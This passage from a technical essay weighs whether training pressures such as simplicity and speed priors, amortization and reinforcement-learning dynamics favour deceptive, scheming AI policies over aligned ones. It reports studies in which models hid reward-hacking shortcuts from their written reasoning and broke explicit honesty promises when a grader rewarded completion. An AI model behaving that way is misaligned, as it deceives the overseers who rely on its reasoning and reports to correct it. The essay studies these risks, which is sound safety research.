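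A deceptive policy could avoid both problems by working out the conclusion again during its ordinary planning whenever it needs it, but that takes time. It could also keep the conclusion in an external memory, such as a file of notes that an agent carries from one task to the next. Carlsmith thinks this starts to resemble storage in the parameters, though he allows that there may be important differences. One is that gradient descent adjusts parameters, not the text of a file, so it can't directly entrench the note. Developers can also read the file.

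The more such conclusions a policy stores, the closer it comes to a policy that cares about the task itself. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other wants money to spend on paperclips. He would bet on the first to do better, because that person has a feel for bricks that general reasoning about money may not replace. A deceptive policy could acquire the same habits and preferences, but it would have to store them as well as its hidden goal. Carlsmith considers this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

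Deriving the conclusion each time may take parameters too. The network needs a general planner in any case, but it also needs parameters that make the planner consider what training will do to the network and pass the answer to the part that chooses the next action. A standard network can't run its early layers again in the same pass, so it may also need a second copy of the planner. Twenty extra bits would cancel the deceptive policy's lead in the example but would hardly affect a lead of a million parameters.

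### Counting speed and simplicity together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares three programs. The fast honest program stores a procedure for finding out what its current task calls for, and pursues that. The simple deceptive program stores the simplest possible goal, and in every episode it works out that it should do well at the current task, and then what that task is. The fast deceptive program stores everything the fast honest program does, plus a hidden goal and a quick test for deployment, such as looking for the factors of RSA-2048.

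| Program | Description length | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | 30 bits | 1,000 steps |
| Simple deceptive | 10 bits | 1,010 steps |
| Fast deceptive | 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 bits | 1,001 steps |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so no mixture of the two priors favours it. The simple deceptive program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one but takes ten more steps. If each step adds a penalty of $\lambda$ bits, the mixture favours the honest program when $10\lambda > 20$, or $\lambda > 2$.

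Whether deception is advantageous therefore depends on whether storing a useful fact takes fewer resources than working it out again. The post argues that it usually does, because a search for the fact has to consider and reject other candidates. Its evidence is that programmers have improved the search heuristics in chess programs so much that an unimproved program would need exponentially more computing power to match a few years of this work. The author presents this as an intuition and invites others to test it.

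If storing is more efficient, though, a deceptive program can do it too. It then becomes something like the fast deceptive program, which is only slightly worse than the honest one. The argument still favors the honest program, but its advantage over that competitor may be very small.

The post also proposes a training schedule that should favour the honest program. Developers start by allowing only a few passes through the network for each action and allow more only if the network performs badly. Both deceptive programs have to do what the honest program does and more, so the honest one should succeed first. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* objects that the schedule would probably need too much computation to be competitive, and that a single increase might admit several kinds of program at once. With the numbers in the table, raising the limit from 950 steps to 1,050 would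 admit all three.

A commenter questioned having each program call the same general optimizer and give it a goal, since nobody knows how to train a network whose reasoning is so cleanly separate from its goals. The author replied that the case against deception would only get stronger if a goal consisted of many heuristics, because a hidden goal would then take up much more space.

Memory is a more serious problem for the argument, as the author concedes. If a network can carry information between episodes outside its weights, it can reason once and reuse the result in other episodes, and there may be no effective speed prior at all. The author therefore recommends that developers avoid giving models such memory. An agent that keeps notes for weeks would need to work out only once that it should cooperate, and the stored note would add nothing to the length of its weights.

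### Average and worst-case running cost

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese (2022) argues that penalizing a policy's average computation protects better against deception than penalizing its maximum. Suppose an honest policy needs 10,000 steps of computation for half the levels of a game and 2,000 for the other half. A deceptive policy could use 500 extra steps on its own plans in every easy level and none in the hard ones. Its maximum would still be 10,000, but its average would be 6,250 instead of the honest policy's 6,000.

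The average also has a weakness, because rare deliberation hardly changes it. A policy might make a one-step check on every input and start a 1,000-step investigation only when the check finds something unusual, say once in 10,000 inputs. Together, the checks and investigations add 1.1 steps to the average. If the investigation happens on an easy input, it doesn't raise the maximum either. Developers could make the policy investigate more often by setting more traps and making them more convincing. Colognese expects checks for deception to strengthen a speed prior in this way.

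Colognese describes some ways of applying an average penalty. One lets a network pass its output back to itself as many times as it needs, and penalizes each pass. Another attaches an output to each layer and rewards the network for answering at an early one. A policy that is already deceptive might get around this reward by doing badly at the early layers, which would give it more layers in which to deliberate. A penalty on the number of sequential steps would also miss deliberation that runs in parallel with the task.

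### Whether fast policies generalise

If speed priors work against deception, developers could strengthen them. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, doubts that this would go well, mainly because the fastest policy for a set of training examples may be useless on anything else. A strong enough preference for speed leads to a lookup table that lists the right answer for every training input.

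In a less extreme example, a network must predict how balls bounce around in a box, and during training most balls collide only with their near neighbours. A simplicity prior favours one rule for collisions between any two balls, while a speed prior favours the shortcut of checking only neighbours. With 100 balls, checking every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while checking six neighbours for each ball takes 300. The shortcut fails when the balls start to mix. Hubinger himself replies that training data with enough mixing would rule it out.

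He also cites double descent, a pattern researchers found by training networks of increasing size. As size increases, performance on new data first improves, then worsens until the network is roughly just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and then improves again. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one that does, which is around the size where performance is worst.

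Much of this evidence uses a network's size as a measure of its speed. A commenter pointed out that double-descent experiments vary a network's width, and that networks of the same depth take about the same time to run. Hubinger accepts that the pattern does not seem to hold for depth. Work on scaling has found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform equally well, so developers could penalise depth heavily without losing much performance. Carlsmith reports another objection, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that current models do not fit their training data perfectly. Double descent is therefore a reason not to look for the smallest network that fits its data exactly, but it has little bearing on a developer who keeps the network large and penalises long computation.

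Hubinger's other doubts concern amortization more directly. If a deceptive policy can store its notion of what the developers want, a speed penalty applies only to looking it up. Any workable speed prior must also include some preference for simplicity, because otherwise it produces lookup tables, so the result again depends on the relative weight given to speed and simplicity. He concludes that a stronger preference for speed would probably make training safer on the whole but might make the resulting models less competitive.

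### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

Christiano had earlier considered the case where only computation matters. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), he asks whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a given problem could be a "daemon", meaning a reasoner that solves the problem to serve its own ulterior goals. He suspected not. If a circuit uses complex reasoning to decide whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and assume the answer is "yes". The smaller circuit could also never decide otherwise. This is a pure case of Carlsmith's dilemma, because the smaller circuit keeps the conclusion without the goal behind it.

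This is difficult to prove because the reasoning may not be a separable part of the circuit. Christiano notes that the computations could be tangled together, or even encrypted, so that no efficient procedure could turn the deceptive circuit into a smaller honest one, even though such a circuit might exist. He did not think the question mattered much in itself, because nearly all realistic training involves a strong preference for simplicity.

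Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gives a conditional argument that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. The argument assumes that for some set of tasks, the fastest solution is to learn. For example, each task might be to label a new picture given some labelled ones. The smallest circuit that handles the whole set would then contain a learning procedure, which searches for a good policy and runs it. The argument also assumes that the policy it finds for at least one of the tasks is deceptive. Hubinger then combines the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both, and it runs a deceptive policy on at least one input.

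The argument works because the fastest way to search does not necessarily find the fastest policy. A quick search is likely to find a policy with a short description, because such policies are easy to find. A penalty on computation can therefore select a learner that selects for simplicity, and if simple policies tend to be deceptive, the penalty gives no protection against them. Trying to make the inner selection favour speed too is known as "forwarding" the speed prior. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes one attempt that modelled the inner search as running every possible program a few steps at a time, which gave no tractable answer.

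The argument depends on both suppositions, and commenters questioned the first one as well as the proof itself. One asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have the right policy built in. People use machine learning because they can't write the direct solution down, but the direct solution would be faster if they had it. By Christiano's reasoning, the smallest circuit should skip the unnecessary search just as it skips the unnecessary deception. Hubinger answered that building in the answers stops being practical when there are enough tasks. He would be surprised if anything were much faster than a search such as gradient descent for finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would not work there but still expected good heuristics to beat a general search.

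Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so any property could take its place. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit also has it. The reverse is trivially true, so the two claims are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said that the discussion of learning was there to make its assumptions plausible. The result removes a guarantee that small circuits are safe, but doesn't show that they are likely to be deceptive.

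### Reasoning written out in text

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, developers can measure the length of its deliberation. They could compare that length between honest and deceptive runs of the same task, or penalize the model for each word of reasoning, which would act as an average-case speed prior. Both uses assume that the deliberation appears in the text.

An analysis in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. It looked at reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score. During training, the model used words associated with such shortcuts 61 per cent less often, while signs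 of them in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

If the 26 per cent reflects a rise in the number of shortcuts, a rough calculation gives 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to about 801. Most of the drop in vocabulary would then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut rather than mentioning fewer shortcuts.

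The figures don't show that taking a shortcut started to require less computation. The model may have done the same reasoning in its activations, which takes time but produces no text. It may have learned the shortcut as a habit and no longer needed to reason about it, in which case storing the conclusion did save computation. Or it may have described what it was doing in words that the measurements didn't detect. A penalty on each word would treat the first two cases alike, although only the second uses less computation. Taking a shortcut is also simpler than deceptive alignment, because it doesn't require a long-term goal or a judgment about when to defect.

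Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. A model with that ability could leave its deliberation about deception out of the text. If deceptive runs are consistently longer than honest runs of the same task, that is good evidence that deception takes extra reasoning, but equal lengths don't rule it out, because the extra reasoning may still be there in the activations.

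## Whether gradient descent charges for complexity in the way the arguments assume

Simplicity and speed priors rank policies as if training chose among programs of different lengths and running times. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who criticise counting arguments for deceptive alignment, object that deep learning doesn't work this way. Developers fix a network's structure before training starts, and gradient descent searches only over the values of its parameters. A trillion-parameter network has the same number of parameters, and uses the same amount of arithmetic per pass, whether it ends up aligned or deceptive. Belrose and Pope conclude that priors over programs or circuits of varying size don't apply to neural networks. They prefer to start from research on how real networks generalise.

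### Searching a network of fixed size

Hubinger replied that one can easily modify the formalism to search only over algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does. His critics could not see how and asked for an example. One way is to pad shorter programs. Suppose every program is 100 bits long, and a certain policy needs only the first 40. The machine ignores the other 60 bits, so they can take any value, and $2^{60}$ of the $2^{100}$ programs implement the policy, a share of $2^{-40}$. A policy that needs 50 bits gets a share of $2^{-50}$. Drawing programs of equal length at random therefore reproduces the simplicity prior.

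Even in a network of fixed size, gradient descent could favor simpler policies if a policy that needs less of the network leaves more parameters free to vary, and if gradient descent resembles a random draw. Another participant in the exchange read Hubinger's "bits" this way, as the number needed to single out a set of policies among all the parameter settings a network might start training with.

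The same commenter thought Hubinger had counted carelessly in this space, since more than one parameter setting can produce the model he calls Jesus. For instance, reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, and there are about $2^{8529}$ possible orders. Most of that factor cancels because it applies to both aligned and deceptive policies, but it shows that a list of goals is a poor basis for estimating the number of parameter settings.

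The commenter still found some merit in the argument. A network computes many predictions about the long run as intermediate results, but it needs to compute something that tracks reward almost perfectly only once. If training picked a goal at random from these quantities, it would be more likely to pick a long-run outcome than the quantity that tracks reward. As the commenter acknowledged, this assumes a separate slot for the goal. Belrose and Pope distrust uniform distributions over goals in general, and think they become less plausible the more components a training process has.

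The objection is strongest against speed priors, because a single forward pass takes the same amount of computation however much reasoning the policy does in it. It doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning, because their total running time depends on how much they write.

Counting the parameters a policy uses, as Carlsmith often does, also avoids the objection. Measuring the length of a rewritten program requires the additional assumption that some description of the network is more abstract than the network itself. If a policy's behaviour depended on a trillion numbers with no shorter summary, the rewritten program would just list them. Carlsmith leaves open how well simplicity arguments would work without that assumption.

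Hubinger conceded that little good formal analysis of deceptive alignment has been written down. Most of his own analysis concerned networks that imitate human answers, a case he finds more tractable. He once hoped that a prior over circuits might rule out deception, but he no longer thinks so and now expects more from experiments.

### Small weights

Developers often penalise large weights during training. In its simplest form, the penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss $L$:

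$$L(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength. This is a penalty on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, and it can disagree with a parameter count. Suppose that steering a policy towards some goal takes a total connection strength of 3. One weight of 3 adds 9 to the sum of squares. Nine parallel weights of ⅓ have the same effect and add only 1. A goal that takes a single parameter may therefore be the more expensive one.

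For a component with two uses, the norm gives an intermediate answer. Take a hidden unit with one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$, and suppose that an output needs the signal at strength $ab = 1$. The cheapest setting is $a = b = 1$, for a sum of 2. If two outputs need the signal, separate units cost 4. A shared unit needs only

$$\min_a\left(a^2 + \frac{2}{a^2}\right) = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83.$$

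The second use adds 0.83, compared with 2 for the first. With $k$ uses the total is $2\sqrt{k}$, so each additional use adds less than the one before, but always more than zero.

The deeper a component is, the closer it comes to being counted only once when it is reused. If the signal passes through nine shared weights before a separate final connection to each output, the penalty is 10 for one use and $10 \times 2^{1/10} \approx 10.7$ for two. On this measure, a deceptive policy that reuses a deep planner for a second purpose adds about 7 per cent to the planner's penalty, plus the penalty for whatever supplies the right input. The total increase is small relative to the planner's penalty, but it could be large relative to the difference in penalty between two goals.

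### The volume of settings that implement a policy

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures how much of the parameter space lies close to a solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller $\lambda$ means more parameter settings work nearly as well. If the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, both parameters must be close to zero for the loss to be low, and $\lambda = 1$. If it is $a^2b^2$, either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, and $\lambda = 1/2$. Something like this happens in a real network when a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, because its incoming weight then makes no difference.

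The coefficient has a direct interpretation in Bayesian learning. After $n$ examples that two policies fit equally well, the odds between them are roughly

$$\frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \approx n^{\lambda_A - \lambda_D}.$$

Each additional parameter that a policy has to set precisely raises $\lambda$ by ½, which adds about 10 bits to the complexity penalty after a million examples and about 15 after a billion. Fifty such parameters would add about 500 bits after a million examples, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

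Here a shared component can count just once. If two functions share a parameter $s$ and each has one parameter of its own, the loss is $s^2 + u^2 + v^2$ and $\lambda = 3/2$. With separate copies of $s$, $\lambda$ would be 2. The second use of $s$ increases $\lambda$ only if it requires more precision. For example, if one function tolerates errors in $s$ well enough that its loss depends on $s^4$, the parameter contributes only ¼. Adding a function whose loss depends on $s^2$ raises that to ½. Similarly, a planner that is good enough for one level of a game might need finer tuning before it could plan over decades.

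Volume is awkward for comparing aligned and deceptive policies, though, because the coefficient describes a region where the loss stays low, and the policy's motives can change within that region. A deceptive policy's loss barely depends on whether its goal is stamps or hydrogen, so the parameters that decide between them can vary with little effect on the loss. The same may be true of some parameters that would matter only after training, such as those governing what the policy does once it defects. One would have to identify the deceptive part of the region by some other means before measuring its volume.

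Some evidence suggests that the theory describes agents trained by gradient descent. It predicts that they move from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well. In a gridworld experiment, the agents' shortfall in reward fell in sudden steps while the learning coefficient $\lambda$ rose. But those policies earned different amounts of reward. When an aligned and a deceptive policy earn the same reward, the theory distinguishes them only by $\lambda$, and the effect of that difference on gradient descent depends on how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling.

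### What the Levin bound adds

The Levin bound seems to connect volume with description length, since it says that random parameters rarely implement a complicated function. Carlsmith suspects that this may be close to empty. Given any distribution $P$ over functions, one can describe a function by first describing $P$ and then using a code that gives probable functions short labels. Therefore

$$K(f) \le K(P) + \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + O(1),$$

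and rearranging gives the bound:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+K(P)+O(1)}.$$

This derivation uses no facts about neural networks and works for any distribution that a program can compute. Carlsmith objects that "simpler" then means little more than "more probable".

The bound also holds for a distribution with no preference for simple functions, so it does not establish that such a preference exists. For example, there are $2^{1024}$ functions from ten binary inputs to one binary output. If all are equally likely, the function that always outputs 0 has probability $2^{-1024}$, the same as a function whose outputs come from coin tosses.

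The bound is informative when $P$ has a short description. Suppose that describing a network's structure and the random draw of its starting weights takes 10,000 bits. A function that needs a million bits can then have a probability of at most about $2^{-990{,}000}$. This rules out a bias towards arbitrary, highly complex functions. But for two policies of 960 and 970 bits, both upper limits are greater than 1, so the bound doesn't constrain either policy's probability.

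Carlsmith finds experiments more informative. Chris Mingard, whose work he cites, reports that randomly drawn parameters implement simple functions more often than complex ones. A function counts as simple here if its list of outputs compresses well. One of the experiments used a small network with several binary inputs and a single binary output. Mingard also maintains that the Levin bound is non-trivial, though Carlsmith writes that he doesn't yet understand how. The experiments are evidence of a real bias toward simple functions, but a list of binary outputs is very different from a policy with goals.

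### What pretraining has already paid for

All of these measures apply to a network trained from scratch. In a language model, reinforcement learning starts from the weights $w_0$ left by pretraining on text, so the later stages only have to produce the change $\Delta w = w - w_0$. A world model that both policies use unaltered contributes nothing to $\Delta w$. The change $\Delta w$ is therefore a physical counterpart to what the conditional measure $K(\pi \mid S^*)$ describes, with the pretrained network as $S$. Any long-term planning machinery already in $w_0$ also contributes nothing to $\Delta w$ if it is left unaltered, so a deceptive policy could use it with little further change to the weights.

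*Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that later training needs to change the weights relatively little. It describes the pretrained weights $w_0$ as surrounded by a dense and diverse set of nearby settings that do better on particular tasks. It proposes a training method that tries random changes to the weights, checks which ones help, and combines the resulting models' predictions. This method is more likely to find a good setting when good settings take up more of the volume near $w_0$.

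*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how reinforcement learning changes a model's weight matrices. Keeping only the largest component of each matrix's change, which has rank 1, recovered over 99 per cent of the gains in reasoning. A rank-1 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be written with 8,192 numbers, while the matrix itself has about 16.8 million entries. But a network with 200 such matrices would still need over 1.6 million numbers, far more than a 50-bit pointer. The result concerns reasoning tasks, so it doesn't show how much the weights would have to change to alter a goal. Researchers have also measured the norm of $\Delta w$ in models fine-tuned to misbehave.

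Conditioning on the pretrained network makes sense if pretraining would have produced the same network whatever came next, and if later training changes little of it. But then the total complexity of the finished policy no longer predicts the result. Suppose two world models predict text equally well. The first takes 900 bits and the second takes 905 (both numbers are invented), but the second has a convenient representation of what the developers want.

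| Goal | With world model 1 | With world model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 900 + 30 = 930 bits | 905 + 5 = 910 bits |
| Deceptive | 900 + 20 = 920 bits | 905 + 20 = 925 bits |

The shortest finished policy is aligned and takes 910 bits. But pretraining under a simplicity prior favours world model 1, which is 5 bits shorter, and adding the deceptive goal to that model takes 10 fewer bits than adding the aligned one. Taking the shorter option at each stage therefore produces a deceptive policy 10 bits longer than the shortest policy. With other numbers, the same procedure would favour alignment.

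Gradient descent also has to reach a policy through many small changes. Carlsmith discusses the idea, which he credits partly to Christiano, that a network might start out closer to some schemer than to any aligned policy, because schemers can have so many different goals. He counts this as a claim about where training begins, since a nearby schemer need not have a simple algorithm. In reinforcement learning, the model must also try a behaviour before anyone can reward it, a point that *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes about motivations. Training therefore can't reinforce a simple, well-behaved policy if the model never samples anything like it.

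Even equal rewards can amplify a difference that was there at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and uses it to explain why a model's state before reinforcement learning matters. One can see the effect in a basic policy-gradient update, which changes the score $\theta_a$ of an option $a$ in proportion to

$$p_a(r_a - \bar r),$$

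where $p_a$ is its probability, $r_a$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Suppose a model reasons in an aligned way 60 per cent of the time, in a deceptive way 30 per cent and uselessly 10 per cent. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the last earns 0, so the average is 0.9. The aligned option's score rises in proportion to 0.06 and the deceptive option's in proportion to 0.03. The aligned option pulls further ahead, although its reward is no higher. If the starting frequencies were reversed, deception would pull ahead instead. Neither policy's description length enters the calculation.

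How much training order matters in practice is an empirical question. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour. This fits poorly with the prediction that a network trained on gold coins will end up pursuing hydrogen, although agents in simple environments may have no simpler, unrelated goal available.

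Developers of language models alternate between training objectives, which complicates the question further. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that a model trained this way may learn one general strategy, switch between separate policies, or keep replacing one strategy with another, depending on how easily it can tell the training environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to share circuitry. A network spreads a planner's complexity over many tasks only if it reuses the planner, so the training schedule could affect whether any amortization occurs.

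### Learning one strategy for many environments

Reinforcement learning on many tasks can favour a complicated strategy because it is useful on all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. They tested the framework on several training pipelines and models.

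The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, shows how such accounting works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies it to a policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in an action, $T_t$ its average over the actions the policy takes at step $t$, and $\omega_t$ the factor by which an update multiplies each action's probability. Because an action's trait score never changes,

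$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

The equation for how an update changes a trait's share of a model's answers has no term for description length. If half of the answers show the trait, and the update multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9, the covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 0.05, so the trait's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

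A small calculation shows why variety could have the predicted effect. Suppose that learning a trick for one environment takes $C_L$ updates. Learning a general strategy takes $C_G$ updates once, plus $c$ more to apply it in each environment. With $N$ environments, the general strategy is cheaper when

$$C_G + Nc < N C_L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N > \frac{C_G}{C_L - c}.$$

Suppose the general strategy takes $C_G = 1{,}000$ updates to learn, plus $c = 5$ for each environment, while a separate trick takes $C_L = 50$ updates for each environment. Training experience is amortized because the initial 1,000 updates are shared across all the environments. The two approaches need the same number of updates at about 22 environments. With 10 environments, separate tricks take 500 updates and the general strategy takes 1,050. With 1,000 environments, the tricks take 50,000 and the general strategy takes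 6,000. If the developers can run only 10,000 updates, the general strategy is the only one the model can learn for all 1,000 environments.

*Physics of RL* studies a more detailed model of the same process. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The policy improves at whichever approach it uses more, and improvements carry over to similar environments. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant because it works better from the start or because the policy gets better at it faster. With more environments, it can become dominant from a lower starting frequency, and on logarithmic axes the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line. This result requires that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as strong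 and unrealistic.

A commenter wanted the model to account for what it takes to acquire skills. Reasoning about reward may not be worth learning if it only helps when a policy already has the skill needed for each task. The commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over to many environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking.

Training in varied environments should favour a corrigibly aligned policy over one with a built-in goal of gold coins, because asking what the developers want is useful in every task. A deceptive policy benefits in the same way. If its decision to cooperate takes another 100 updates to learn, it needs 6,100 updates for 1,000 environments, while the aligned policy needs 6,000. The difference is only 0.1 updates per environment, but it still favours the aligned policy. The deceptive policy gains a real advantage only where graders make mistakes, and a model that simply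 wants reward gains the same one. Redwood Research stresses that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that fit training about equally well, and that techniques such as inoculation prompting can help aligned motivations fit nearly as well.

Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then favours what it believes its grader rewards more than the other copy does, that belief influences the model. They avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve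 the prompt or recognise a test.

They applied this method to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
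| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as double quotes over single ones. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better. In a separate test, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading.

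The o3 results fit the idea that tracking a grader becomes worthwhile as training continues, but they don't test van der Weij and colleagues' prediction about variety. That would require varying the number of environments while holding computation fixed, and the researchers only compared checkpoints from one run after different amounts of training. The results also don't separate a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to protect another goal, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

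The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Grader-tracking may become advantageous only with more training, or more varied training, than Olmo received. The two models also started reinforcement learning from different weights, which alone could explain the different results.

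## What circuit studies show about components reused across tasks

Amortization arguments assume that a network with a planner, or a model of people, will reuse it for a second purpose instead of developing another. Researchers can test this assumption on small tasks by finding and comparing the circuits that a trained network uses for each task. A circuit is a set of parts of the network and the connections between them. The tasks studied so far, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers, are far simpler than planning over decades.

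### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately. Attention layers consist of heads, each of which copies information from some positions to others. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from it.

Researchers use activation patching to find the attention heads that matter for a task. They compare two prompts that differ in one detail. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used sentences in which Matthew and Robert have fun at school and one then gives the other a ring. If Robert gives the ring, the next word should be "Matthew", and vice versa. The researchers record every head's output on both prompts, then rerun the model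 on one prompt with a single head's output replaced by that head's output from the other prompt. If this shifts the model's prediction towards the other name, that head affects the answer.

A head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Researchers separate these effects with path patching, which holds later heads at their original outputs, except those whose response they want to measure. They first find the heads that affect the answer directly, then work backwards to the heads that affect those.

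Ablation is simpler. It replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the model's answer changes. Testing components one at a time is slow in a large network, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. It scores component $i$ as

$$\bigl(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the component's activation, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, and $M$ measures the model's preference between the two answers. The score is large if the activation differs between the prompts and the preference is sensitive to it. Researchers keep the highest-scoring components, perhaps the top 1 or 2 per cent, and check how much of the model's behaviour this circuit reproduces when they ablate everything else.

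### Three meanings of "shared"

A claim that two tasks share a circuit can mean that the same components are active in both. It can mean that those components also do the same job in both, such as copying a word into the answer. Or it can mean that a network able to do the first task needs few additional weights to do the second. Only this last meaning concerns how much the second task adds, which the exact form of the amortization argument represents as the conditional complexity $K(\pi \mid S^*)$.

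We can't tell how much additional circuitry a task needs from knowing that it shares a component with another task. For example, a pocket calculator's display does the same job in addition and square roots, however much additional circuitry square roots need.

Researchers who study circuits mostly measure which components are active, and infer what each one does from further tests. The complexity added by a second task is harder to measure because they examine a finished network, whose weights already support both tasks. They would need to find the smallest change that adds the second task to a network that performs only the first.

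### A copying mechanism that serves two tasks

The task with the ring is called indirect-object identification. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found attention heads that detect the repeated name. Inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from that name, and mover heads copy the other name into the answer. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same mechanism in GPT-2 Small.

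The second task looks different. The model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2 per cent at some stage of either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. Both circuits use duplicate detection and mover heads. The name circuit also uses the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which makes whatever word it attends to less likely, while the colour circuit instead uses three heads that pass on which object the question is about.

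GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, although it always picked one of the three colours listed. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is good evidence that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks.

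The experiment provides less evidence about how much complexity reuse adds. The researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, which the network could not reliably determine itself. The heads could be reused but lacked a useful input, and the experiment doesn't show how many weights it would take to supply one. Similarly, a deceptive policy could have a capable planner but no mechanism for giving it the relevant facts about training.

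Circuits for other tasks overlapped much less with the name and colour circuits. The circuit for choosing a year later than a given one had 18 components, of which three were in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. The circuit for recalling capital cities had 16 components, of which four were in both of those circuits.

Overlap also fell in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the name task with the ten most important for the colour task, and found five in common in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of GPT-2 XL's top heads for names still acted as mover heads on the colour task. The researchers suggest that larger networks offer more paths to the same result. If so, a large network may have several copies of a mechanism that appears only once in a small one, and we can't assume that two uses of planning rely on the same planner.

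### The same heads on altered prompts

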